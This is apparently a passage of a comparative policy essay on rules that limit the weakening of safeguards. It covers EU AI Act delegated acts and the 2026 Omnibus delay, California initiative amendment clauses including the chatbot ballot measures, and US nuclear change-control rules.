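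The Commission must change this threshold by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. But Article 51 does not ban lowering protection, so the Commission can raise the threshold and free some models from the presumption without showing that overall protection stays the same. *Article 52* also lets the Commission update the criteria for designating individual models as posing a systemic risk, again without such a ban.

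The Act's reasons for changing the threshold can support either lowering or raising it. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs routine, which developers can cite as a reason to raise it. Recital 111 adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risk. Critics can cite this against an arbitrary increase, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law.

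If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It could still be classified as a systemic risk if evaluations showed such capabilities or the Commission designated it. But the Commission might have to discover the model and make the case for classifying it, whereas the old threshold would have required the developer to notify the EU's AI Office and prove that the model was an exception.

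Lawmakers may have had a good reason to leave out the ban. They could foresee that the threshold would need correcting, and if it could only fall, it might eventually cover many ordinary models. But without the ban, the Commission can relax the rule for the most powerful models more easily than it can remove a hiring tool from Annex III.

### Removing a hiring tool from the list

Suppose that in early 2028 the Commission wants to remove job-application filtering software from Annex III. It must first show that the software no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

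Article 7 lists eleven factors to weigh, and several would count against removal. Many employers use such software, applicants have much less power than employers, and they often cannot opt out. The Commission also must not treat harm to fundamental rights as easily reversible. It could support removal by citing the benefits of faster hiring, recruiters' ability to overrule the software, and other EU laws that give rejected applicants a remedy. Good evidence that current products do not discriminate would support removal more than any of these.

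The Commission must then show that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. This is difficult because the AI Act would no longer require the software's maker to check its training data for bias, or employers to assign competent people to oversee the software. The Commission could argue that these duties had become pointless because the risk had gone. It could also argue that data protection and discrimination law now protect applicants equally well, since the Article 7 test covers protection under all EU law. A trade union might reply that those laws already applied when the software was on the list, so removing the AI Act's duties must leave applicants with less protection. The Commission's answer would be stronger if the EU had passed a new law on hiring software since the listing.

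If the Commission notified the act on 1 March 2028, Parliament and the Council would have until 1 June to object, or 1 September with the extension. Under the EU treaties, the Council needs a qualified majority of governments to object, and Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against an objection. The conditions for removal are strict, but opponents of a removal must assemble one of these majorities to block it.

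If neither objected, a member state, Parliament or the Council could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the act, normally within about two months of publication. Applicants and trade unions would find it harder to sue directly, but they could reach the Court through a national case. For example, a rejected applicant might sue the software's maker for failing to meet its duties under the Act. If the maker answered that its product was no longer high-risk, the national judge could ask the Court of Justice whether the removal was valid.

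The Court would decide for itself what "overall level of protection" means, because that is a question of law. It would probably defer more to the Commission on whether the evidence showed that protection had not fallen. EU courts usually give the Commission wide discretion in technical assessments and look for clear errors, missing evidence and poor reasoning. A decision backed by a careful study might therefore survive even if the judges had doubts, but the Commission's bare assurance probably would not be enough.

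Under Anthropic's policy, the company alone judges whether it is weakening a safeguard. The AI Act puts a stronger check on this judgement. The Commission also makes the first judgement about its own proposal, but other institutions can challenge it, and a court can strike down the result.

### How lawmakers postponed the duties

The limits on the Commission did not prevent a much larger change to the same rules. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. Parliament confirmed its negotiating position in a vote on 25 March 2026, and talks began the next day (Council of the EU, 2026). The negotiators reached a deal in May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report. The Council approved it on 29 June.

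The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the result. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

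Nobody had to prove that the delay left protection intact, because the ban on lowering protection applies only to powers that Parliament and the Council delegated to the Commission. The two bodies could still change the law through their ordinary procedure. The EU treaties require them to aim for a high level of protection in laws of this kind, but do not forbid every reduction. Read literally, the new dates also postpone Article 7, which would prevent the Commission from adding or removing uses until December 2027.

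In the same law, Parliament and the Council again barred the Commission from lowering protection. Under a new provision, the Commission must limit some duties for AI in products where other EU safety laws already provide equal or better protection, but only if the overall level of protection under the AI Act does not fall.

The Commission itself had proposed the delay. Ordinary legislation let it propose a weakening that it might not have been able to justify under Article 7. But this route required approval from both Parliament and the Council, whereas a delegated act takes effect if neither objects, and the extra scrutiny made a difference. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the negotiators restored a duty to register systems even when their makers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules. They also restored a stricter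 test for using sensitive personal data to correct bias.

A supermajority rule might have stopped the law, depending on how it counted abstentions. The 423 supporters made up 88% of those who voted for or against, but only 59% of Parliament's 720 seats. If weakening the Act had required two thirds of all seats, supporters would have needed 480 votes, 57 more than they had. Some who abstained might have voted differently under such a rule.

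### The case for delay and the case against it

The main argument for delay was that technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the Act's general requirements, were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the Act. The Omnibus cites these problems and the risk that costs would rise significantly. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the delay inevitable because companies had practically no chance of meeting the original deadline.

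Supporters described the change differently. Arba Kokalari, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, said they were pressing the "pause" button on the AI Act and cutting bureaucracy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said "This is not about backing down from the rules" when the Commission presented its proposal, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. After the deal, she promised simpler rules "without lowering the bar on safety", according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*.

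One argument against the delay is that it harms the people these systems are used to assess. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2027, for example, loses the protection that lawmakers had promised for 2026. Late standards also explain only part of the delay. An employer can choose a competent person to oversee hiring software without a technical standard, yet the Omnibus postponed that duty too. And national governments were responsible for setting up the missing authorities, so the governments in the Council were partly excusing their own lateness.

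Lobbying is another reason to doubt the stated reasons. TRT World mentions reports that large American and European technology companies pressed Brussels to ease the rules, and that the American government also raised concerns. This does not prove that the stated reasons were false, since companies would complain about missing standards whether or not they disliked the law.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Omnibus from the other side. She thinks the AI Act overregulates, especially by demanding too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. If she is right about the rules, the delay postponed the burden without fixing them. Lawmakers may also face the same pressure again in late 2027. The Omnibus asks the Commission to have the support tools ready in time to avoid further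 delays, but it does not prevent another postponement.

### Whether a delay is a weakening

The delay weakened the Act. The original dates would have required a company launching a new hiring tool in January 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements before selling it, but the Omnibus lets the company sell the tool without meeting them.

The delay can also have effects after it ends. The Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The Omnibus postponed that cut-off along with the duties. If a company sells one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. Frequent updates may bring many tools under the rules, but a company will usually be the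 first to judge whether its own update is significant. The rule is stricter for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

Defenders can fairly say that less protection was lost than it seems on paper, because duties without standards or enforcers might have produced little beyond paperwork. This helps to justify the change, but the change still weakened the Act. The Omnibus also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. If a court had to decide whether the law as a whole lowered the "overall" level of protection, lawyers could set this ban against the delay, even though the ban does nothing for rejected job applicants.

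Lawmakers could have given companies more time without the lasting exemption, as they did elsewhere in the same law. Providers whose systems generate synthetic images, sound or text must mark the output as artificial. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 received four extra months, after which the duty applies to those systems too. A similar rule for hiring software would have given companies until December 2027 to comply, and then covered every tool still on sale.

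## California ballot measures: amendments must further the law's purpose

The EU's ban on lowering protection binds the Commission but not the lawmakers who wrote it. In California, voters can impose a similar ban on lawmakers. Since 1911, Californians have been able to pass laws directly through initiatives, which go on the ballot if enough voters sign a petition. Under the state constitution, the legislature can amend such a law only with the voters' approval, "unless the initiative statute permits amendment or repeal without their approval". An initiative's drafters can therefore choose which amendments to allow, and many allow only those that further the law's purpose. Lawmakers can then strengthen the law on their own but need the voters' approval to weaken it.

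The legislature cannot escape this limit by first deleting the clause that contains it, because the deletion would also amend the initiative. It also cannot change the constitution without a statewide vote. So the two-step evasion that worked in Hungary would fail in California if the courts enforce the constitution. However, the legislature can weaken an ordinary statute such as SB 53 by a simple majority.

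### Proposition 24: a majority to strengthen, the voters to weaken

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, withdrew a privacy initiative after the legislature agreed to pass a privacy law instead. Businesses soon began lobbying to loosen that law. Mactaggart returned in 2020 with Proposition 24, an initiative that expanded the law and restricted how the legislature could amend it. Proposition 24 also created a privacy agency and required it to regulate automated decision-making, such as the use of software to decide whom to hire.

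A majority of each house of the legislature can amend Proposition 24 if the changes are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this Act". The proposition's statement of purpose adds that amendments should not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy". Lawmakers could therefore extend the rules on automated decisions to more companies with a majority vote and the governor's signature. If they wanted to exempt small AI companies from those rules, they could still pass the exemption by a majority, but it would take effect only if voters approved it at a statewide election.

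Most of the notable amendments since 2020 have strengthened the law. In 2023 the legislature added immigration status to the list of sensitive data, and in 2024 it added data from a person's nervous system. Another 2024 amendment confirmed that the law covers personal information that an AI system can reproduce. In 2025 lawmakers required web browsers to offer a setting that tells every site not to sell the user's data. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a 2026 bill, SB 923, that lets people demand that a business delete data it collected about them from other sources, not just data it collected from them directly. None of these amendments seems to have drawn a lawsuit under the amendment clause. Privacy groups had little to object to, and a business would struggle to persuade a judge that stronger privacy protections fail to further the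 law's purpose.

The clause protects less against changes to the privacy agency's regulations. Early drafts of its rules on automated decisions covered software that substantially helped a person decide. After heavy lobbying by businesses, the agency limited the final rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces the person's decision. The regulations must also further the law's purposes, but the agency did not need voters' approval to narrow its drafts.

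### How the court decided what furthers a purpose

If the legislature and its critics disagree about whether an amendment furthers an initiative's purpose, a court decides. The leading case concerns Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance initiative. The initiative required insurers to cut their rates to at least 20% below those of a year earlier and to get the state insurance commissioner's approval before changing them again. Without voter approval, the legislature could amend the initiative only to further its purposes, and only by a two-thirds vote of each house.

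In 1990 both houses voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance from the rate cut and the approval rule. A surety insurer promises to pay if someone else fails to meet an obligation, such as finishing a building. Under the exemption, these insurers could use new rates as soon as they filed them with the commissioner. The legislature declared that the exemption furthered the initiative's purpose by clarifying how the initiative applied to surety insurance.

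Voter Revolt, the group that had drafted Proposition 103, joined an existing lawsuit to challenge the exemption. A trial court upheld the exemption, but the California Supreme Court struck it down in *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). Amwest, a surety insurer, wanted the judges to defer to the legislature's view of its own amendment, while Voter Revolt wanted them to decide the question for themselves. The court chose a test between the two. It would presume that the legislature had acted within its power, and would uphold the exemption if "by any reasonable construction" it furthered the initiative's purposes.

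The court had a practical reason for not deferring more to the legislature. If lawmakers could weaken an initiative merely by declaring that the change furthered its purpose, future drafters might refuse to let them amend anything. The legislature would then need a statewide vote even to correct a drafting error.

Although the test sounds lenient, the judges examined each defence of the exemption and rejected all of them:

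- **Clarification.** Insurance law had plainly covered surety insurance before 1988, and Proposition 103 had not changed which kinds of insurance it covered. The legislature had altered the initiative, not clarified it.
- **Reasonable rates.** Amwest argued that surety rates were already stable and affordable. The judges replied that the approval rule existed to prevent future abuses, so a good record did not make it unnecessary.
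- **The commissioner's workload.** Amwest also argued that the exemption would free the commissioner to concentrate on car insurance and other matters that worried voters more. But the voters had deliberately given the commissioner more work, and surety insurance made up less than 1% of the business in question.

Amwest also wanted the court to consider only the initiative's general statement of purpose, which included encouraging "a competitive insurance marketplace". Defenders of almost any deregulation could appeal to a goal that broad. The court instead looked at the whole initiative, its history and the material sent to voters, and inferred that two major purposes were to cut rates and to require that rates be approved in advance.

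All the justices agreed that the exemption was invalid. Justice Stanley Mosk wrote separately that judges should consider the legislature's opinion but owe it no deference. The majority stressed that it was deciding only whether the exemption furthered the initiative's purposes, not whether it was wise. Under this test, even a sensible exemption needs the voters' approval if it conflicts with what they originally chose.

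No supermajority rule would have stopped the legislature from passing the exemption in 1990, because nobody in either house voted against it. The purpose test did protect the initiative, but the exemption stood for more than five years before the court struck it down. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), the ruling made possible about $100 million in rate cuts for surety customers.

The test also depends on someone being willing to sue. Advocacy groups have monitored Proposition 103 for decades, and Consumer Watchdog's *Amendments to Prop 103* (2026) still cites *Amwest* in a dispute over legislative changes to the initiative. An initiative drafted by a company might have no such defenders, or the company might be its main defender.

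Courts applying the test also do not judge whether an initiative's purpose is good. The only earlier published decision on such a clause, from 1924, concerned the Alien Land Law, an initiative aimed at Japanese immigrants that barred them from owning land. The legislature had extended the ban to using, cultivating and occupying land, and the state supreme court upheld the extension because it furthered the law's purpose.

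### The chatbot measures

In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children from AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had written the bill, responded by proposing similar rules in a ballot initiative. OpenAI then filed a rival initiative that largely repeated a chatbot law Newsom had already signed, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections.

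Even an initiative that repeats existing law can change how hard that law is to amend. The legislature could strengthen the existing chatbot law with a simple majority. If voters had approved the same rules as an initiative, lawmakers could have amended them only in the ways OpenAI's text allowed.

On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a joint measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, pay for independent safety audits and stop showing targeted advertising to children. It dropped the original Common Sense proposal's ban on children using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The legislature could amend the joint measure by a two-thirds vote of each house with the governor's signature, but only if the changes were "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure".

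This clause resembles Proposition 103's more than Proposition 24's. The table shows how many votes such clauses require in the 80-seat Assembly and the 40-seat Senate. It includes Proposition 22, a 2020 initiative that exempted companies such as Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as employees. The companies spent $200 million on the campaign.

| Initiative | Share needed to further its purpose | Assembly votes | Senate votes | Senators who can block |
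|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 24 (privacy) | Majority | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| Proposition 103 (insurance) | Two thirds | 54 | 27 | 14 |
| Joint chatbot measure | Two thirds | 54 | 27 | 14 |
| Proposition 22 (drivers) | Seven eighths | 70 | 35 | 6 |

Under all four, an amendment that does not further the purpose needs the voters' approval.

Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* lists three other AI initiatives from the same period. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity proposed a state board that could reverse OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. Alexander Oldham filed the other two, one of which would have created a commission to license AI companies and decide whether they could expand their systems' capabilities. Each of these proposals was unlikely to become law. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's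 Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives submitted since 1911. Only 19% gathered enough signatures to reach the ballot, and voters approved 35% of those.

### Locking in a weak rule

Critics of the joint measure argued that its rules were weak and that the amendment clause would keep them weak. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for eight advocacy groups, complained to lawmakers that the two-thirds rule would make it hard to strengthen the protections as AI changed. They said these "handcuffs" gave developers certainty but harmed the public. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett, one of the signatories, said he suspected that this was why OpenAI wanted a ballot measure.

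The measure's text supports much of their complaint that it was weak. It defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out depression and other mental harm. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. The full safety audits would have stayed secret. The measure did let children and their parents sue individually for actual harm under other state laws.

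Suppose voters had approved the measure and researchers later found that chatbots were making many children depressed. Lawmakers might want to add mental harm to the definition. They would need 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so 14 senators alone could block the change. If it passed, a chatbot company could sue, arguing that the voters had deliberately limited the definition to physical injury. The company could also cite the favorable references to "economic progress" and innovation, alongside child safety, in the measure's findings.

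Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* describes a letter from a second group of critics, who singled out the reference to economic progress as a threat to future rules. The danger seems real but limited, because the findings also declared that any use of AI by children "must be safe", and *Amwest* requires courts to presume that an amendment is valid. A judge who read the measure as a whole would probably accept the wider definition. The two-thirds vote looks like a bigger obstacle than the lawsuit.

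The legislature could also have passed a stronger rule by a simple majority and asked voters to approve it, although that would have meant waiting for an election and probably fighting an expensive campaign. Or it could have passed a separate law on a matter the measure did not address. In *People v. Superior Court (Pearson)* (2010), the state's supreme court confirmed that lawmakers may regulate what an initiative neither specifically authorises nor prohibits. State Senator Steve Padilla's proposed moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots might have qualified, but a new definition of severe harm inside the measure would not have.

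Common Sense Media defended the joint proposal as "the strongest measure of its kind in the United States", and repeated the claim in a later statement to the broadcaster KQED that did not directly address the critics' letter. Protecting the rules from industry lobbying would make sense if they were strong, and Newsom's veto had shown that advocates could not rely on the ordinary legislative route. But the purpose test would already have required voters' approval for any amendment that openly weakened the rules. The two-thirds rule mainly added protection against weakenings that a court might mistake for improvements, and it made every real improvement harder to pass. Proposition 24's clause would have avoided most of this problem.

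### An ordinary law instead

OpenAI paused its campaign to get the joint measure onto the ballot but did not immediately withdraw the measure. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI told Decrypt that the company was using it as a threat. He said OpenAI had $10 million in its campaign committee and could pay to collect signatures if lawmakers did not do what it wanted. California allows sponsors to withdraw an initiative before the election, so they can offer to drop it in exchange for a law they like better. A clause that makes an initiative hard to amend strengthens their position, because lawmakers who refuse a deal may be unable to fix the initiative if voters pass it.

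The two sides settled the matter in the legislature. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, sometimes heatedly, and then supported it. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part, and Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

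The law goes further than the joint measure in at least one respect. It holds companies liable for failing to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that isolates users from family and friends. Critics had wanted protection against such mental harm, which the ballot measure's definition of severe harm left out.

Adam's Law is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can strengthen it by a simple majority when new dangers appear, and companies can lobby the same majority to weaken it. The 2018 privacy law was in the same position for two years before Mactaggart took it to the voters.

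## US nuclear plants: prior approval only for changes that reduce safety

In California, a court decides whether an amendment weakens a voter-approved law, sometimes years after the amendment takes effect. Nuclear power plants change their equipment and procedures far too often for a court to review each change. Under US rules, a plant's operator first judges whether a change would reduce safety. If it concludes that the change would not, it can make the change without prior approval, but must document and report it. Otherwise, it needs prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

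### Emergency plans, security plans and quality programmes

Reactor licences contain conditions on changing three sets of documents. The emergency plan describes how the operator would respond to a release of radiation. The security plans cover guards, their training and defence against cyberattacks. The quality assurance programme describes how the operator checks that equipment and work meet the required standards. The table summarizes the conditions from eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

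| Document | When the operator may act alone | Report to the NRC | What a weakening change needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, section 50.54(q) | Its analysis shows that the plan stays as effective and still meets NRC standards | Within 30 days after the change, with a summary of the analysis | Licence amendment |
| Security plans, section 50.54(p) | The plan's effectiveness does not decrease | Within two months after the change | Licence amendment |
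| Quality programme, section 50.54(a) | The change does not reduce commitments the NRC has accepted | In regular updates to the plant's safety report | NRC approval, or 60 days without a decision |

The emergency plan rule has the most exact test. A change is a "reduction in effectiveness" if it "results in reducing the licensee's capability to perform an emergency planning function" in a radiological emergency. An emergency planning function is any capability or resource needed to prepare for or respond to such an emergency. The test therefore depends on what the operator can do, so an operator may cut a job if the remaining staff can do the work equally well. A change that slows the response can be a reduction even if it keeps every job.

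The security rule does not define a decrease in effectiveness, but the quality rule lists several kinds of change that do not count as reductions. This settles some classification questions before anyone has a stake in the answer. The list includes adopting a newer NRC-approved standard and replacing specific job titles with generic ones. A reorganisation is on the list only if the people who check quality stay sufficiently independent of cost and schedule.

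If the NRC does not respond within 60 days to a proposed weakening of the quality programme, the change counts as accepted, so an overworked regulator could let it through by doing nothing. For emergency and security plans, the old version stays in force until the NRC approves the new one.

The emergency plan rule also makes voluntary improvements hard to undo. It defines the plan to include every change the operator has made, with or without approval. If an operator adds a second radiation specialist to each shift, it may need the NRC's permission to remove that specialist later, even if the original plan required only one. This gives operators a reason not to add more than they must, much as Karnofsky expected AI companies to promise less if their promises were hard to take back.

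### The separate test for changes to the plant

A different rule, section 50.59, covers changes to the plant's equipment and operating procedures. Its reference point is the operator's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows that it can withstand various accidents. The operator first checks whether a more specific rule applies to the change. If none does, it checks whether the change affects how the plant performs a safety-related or other design function, or the analysis showing that the plant will perform that function.

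If so, the operator compares the change with eight criteria, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. It needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
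- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis used in the safety report.

A plant also needs a licence amendment if the change alters its technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. Otherwise it can make the change without the NRC's prior approval, but it must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

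The word "minimal" dates from a revision in the late 1990s. The earlier rule required approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC (1999) records that the agency's commissioners asked for a new version that would allow minimal increases in risk. This spares the NRC from reviewing trivial changes, but small increases can add up. Guidance on the rule treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit. If the limit is 100 units and the current dose is 20, the first change may add 8 units and the next may add 7.2, which is 10% of the remaining gap. The dose would stay below the limit, but ten such changes could raise it to about 72 units, using up most of the original safety margin without NRC approval, unless it first reached a lower guideline value for that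 type of accident.

Because section 50.59 gives way to more specific rules, an operator cannot use it to make a "minimal" cut to its emergency plan.

### Lengthening a response time

Suppose a plant's emergency plan requires a dose assessor, who estimates how much radiation will reach nearby towns, to arrive within 60 minutes of an alert. The operator has trouble hiring assessors who live close enough and wants to allow 90 minutes.

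The operator first identifies which emergency functions the change affects. NRC guidance covers each function, including assigning responsibilities and organising on-site staff. A later dose estimate could delay advice to local officials on whether to evacuate, so the operator has to consider that function too.

The operator then compares its capability before and after the change. For up to half an hour, the plant would lack a specialist whom the old plan guaranteed. That looks like a reduction, and the hiring problem doesn't change this, since it only explains why the operator wants the change. But if the operator has also installed software that lets the crew already on site produce an equally good estimate within 15 minutes, it could argue that its capability has not fallen. To support this, it might run timed drills and check that the crew member using the software has no other urgent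 job during those minutes.

If the analysis shows no reduction, the operator can adopt the 90-minute limit immediately. It must report the change within 30 days, with a summary of its analysis, and keep the record for three years.

If the analysis shows a reduction, the operator must apply for a licence amendment and wait for approval before making the change. The application includes every affected page of the plan and a letter explaining the change, the reason for it and why the revised plan would still meet NRC standards. The NRC can approve a plan that is less capable than the old one if it still meets those standards. By contrast, the European Commission may not remove a use from the EU's high-risk list if that would lower overall protection.

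NRC inspectors can later select a change that the operator made without prior approval and read the full analysis. They might find that the drills used only the most experienced crew and conclude that the operator should have applied for approval. They could then cite a violation, and the operator would have to restore the old response time or submit an application. By then, the plant would have operated for months under a weaker plan. The operator must also have the emergency programme reviewed by people who do not run it, normally every year and at least every two years, and they may catch the mistake sooner.

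### How well operators classify their own changes

An operator avoids an application, and perhaps a long wait, if it wrongly decides that it can make a change without approval. An AI company has the same conflict of interest when it judges its own revisions, but the nuclear operator has to leave a written analysis for an outsider to check.

In the 1990s, operators and the NRC disagreed about what section 50.59 required. For years, Millstone, a plant in Connecticut, had routinely moved its whole reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although its safety report described moving only part of the core as normal practice. The NRC then examined how operators across the industry used the rule. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, Thompson (1997) asked the commissioners to seek comments on new guidance, partly because industry practice differed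 from what NRC staff expected. The new guidance also covered questions that earlier guidance had not, so some of the disagreement probably came from an unclear rule rather than from operators evading it.

The emergency plan rule was once vague too. An older version, preserved in Chan Robles' *Conditions of licenses*, required approval for changes that decreased a plan's effectiveness. But it did not define a decrease or expressly require operators to keep an analysis showing that a change did not cause one. NRC (2011) added the current definition and the analysis requirement as part of a wider revision of the emergency rules, following a comprehensive review.

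The best-known failure happened at San Onofre in California, where Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators with a new design. The company relied largely on section 50.59 instead of asking the NRC to approve the design as a whole. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. The plant never restarted. NRC inspectors questioned whether the company had properly assessed its changes to the methods of analysis, which the eighth criterion covers. A full review might still have missed the problem, because the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the conditions that made the tubes vibrate.

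These cases show that operators can misclassify their own changes, but not how often they do. Mistakes are discovered when equipment fails or an inspector happens to choose the right file, while correct decisions to proceed without approval attract no attention. Enforcement records also omit cases where a cautious operator applied for approval it did not need.

### What approval costs

A change that weakens an emergency or security plan can take many months to approve. Under new hearing rules described in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), disputes over licence amendments generally fall into a category that usually follows a 12-month schedule. This schedule is a target for contested cases, and unopposed requests can move faster.

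The industry complains about wasted effort as well as delay. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, said in 2025 that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) recounts that operators made a similar complaint after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they thought detailed new rules distracted them from serious safety problems. If they were right, too many approval requirements can make a plant less safe. The current rules limit this danger by letting operators make neutral changes and improvements without prior approval.

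In an emergency, operators can also depart from a licence condition if public safety requires it immediately and they see no adequate way to comply. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, but the NRC does not have to. A second exception lets operators depart from their licences to meet national security objectives during an emergency established by Congress or the president. Because this exception relaxes the rules for a purpose other than safety, operators can use it only when the national command authority has set the objectives through the NRC.

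### The regulator also needs a reason to tighten

eCFR's *Backfitting* normally requires the NRC to show, before it imposes a "backfit" on an existing plant, that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new NRC rule or a new interpretation of an old one.

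Suppose the NRC wanted to require every plant to have a dose assessor on site within 45 minutes. It would have to estimate how much the faster response would reduce the risk to the public and weigh this against the cost of hiring more specialists. It would also consider whether the requirement would make the plant harder to run. If the benefit were small, the NRC could not impose the requirement, although any operator could adopt it voluntarily.

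The NRC can skip this test to make a plant comply with existing requirements or its own written commitments, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or to redefine what protection is adequate. It must document why an exception applies, though in urgent cases it can act first and document the reason later. If a backfit is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC must require it whatever the cost, and can consider cost only when choosing between ways to achieve that protection.

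The two sets of rules therefore favour the existing arrangements at any plant that is already adequately safe. The operator needs the NRC's consent to weaken its plans, and the NRC needs a strong justification to make the operator strengthen them. This gives operators some assurance that a plant they have paid for will remain lawful, but it can also preserve outdated safeguards or keep out modest improvements.

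Neither set of rules prevents the NRC from relaxing its own regulations, which an operator cannot do. The NRC can use its ordinary procedure of publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons. In July 2026, for example, it proposed to drop its long-standing requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on more explicit numerical limits.

### The rewriting ordered in 2025

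On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* reported that the order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, with a final deadline of 23 November 2026. The NRC did not publish its main proposal on reactors until July 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final version was expected in December.

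That proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give operators more freedom under section 50.59. They could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accidents or malfunctions. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC approval if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking the accuracy of their models. Numerical estimates could be easier to inspect than verbal arguments. But an operator that can also choose a new method has more control over the numbers, and San Onofre shows how much can depend on a model. The checking programme would have to replace much of the protection that the eighth criterion now provides.

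The NRC has already made a similar change through guidance. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) reports that since 11 June operators have been able to use an alternative to the eight criteria, subject to some clarifications. The method comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, so the companies subject to the rule helped write the test for when they need permission.

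For newer reactor designs, the July proposal would make it harder for the NRC to order changes and easier for operators to make them. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC could no longer change a certified design just to make reactors more standardised. Operators could depart from some of the most protected parts of a design without an exemption. The NRC cites the construction of two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where some of the changes that needed its approval may not have mattered for safety. The loss of protection may be small, since greater standardisation does not always improve safety either, but both changes shift power from the regulator to the operator.

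The proposal would also remove emergency planning language that the NRC considers less important for safety. A more radical approach would stop comparing a new emergency plan with the old one and require only that it meet the NRC's fixed standards. Operators could then add safeguards without worrying that they would have to keep them. But they could also reduce any plan that exceeded the standards to the minimum without prior approval.

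A second proposal followed in September. Its aims include updating how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, which the backfit rule covers (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). It would also reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. That could save effort on records nobody reads, but inspectors need some of them to check how operators classified their changes. In February, the agency had hoped to publish this proposal in May and the final rule on 23 November, according to NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

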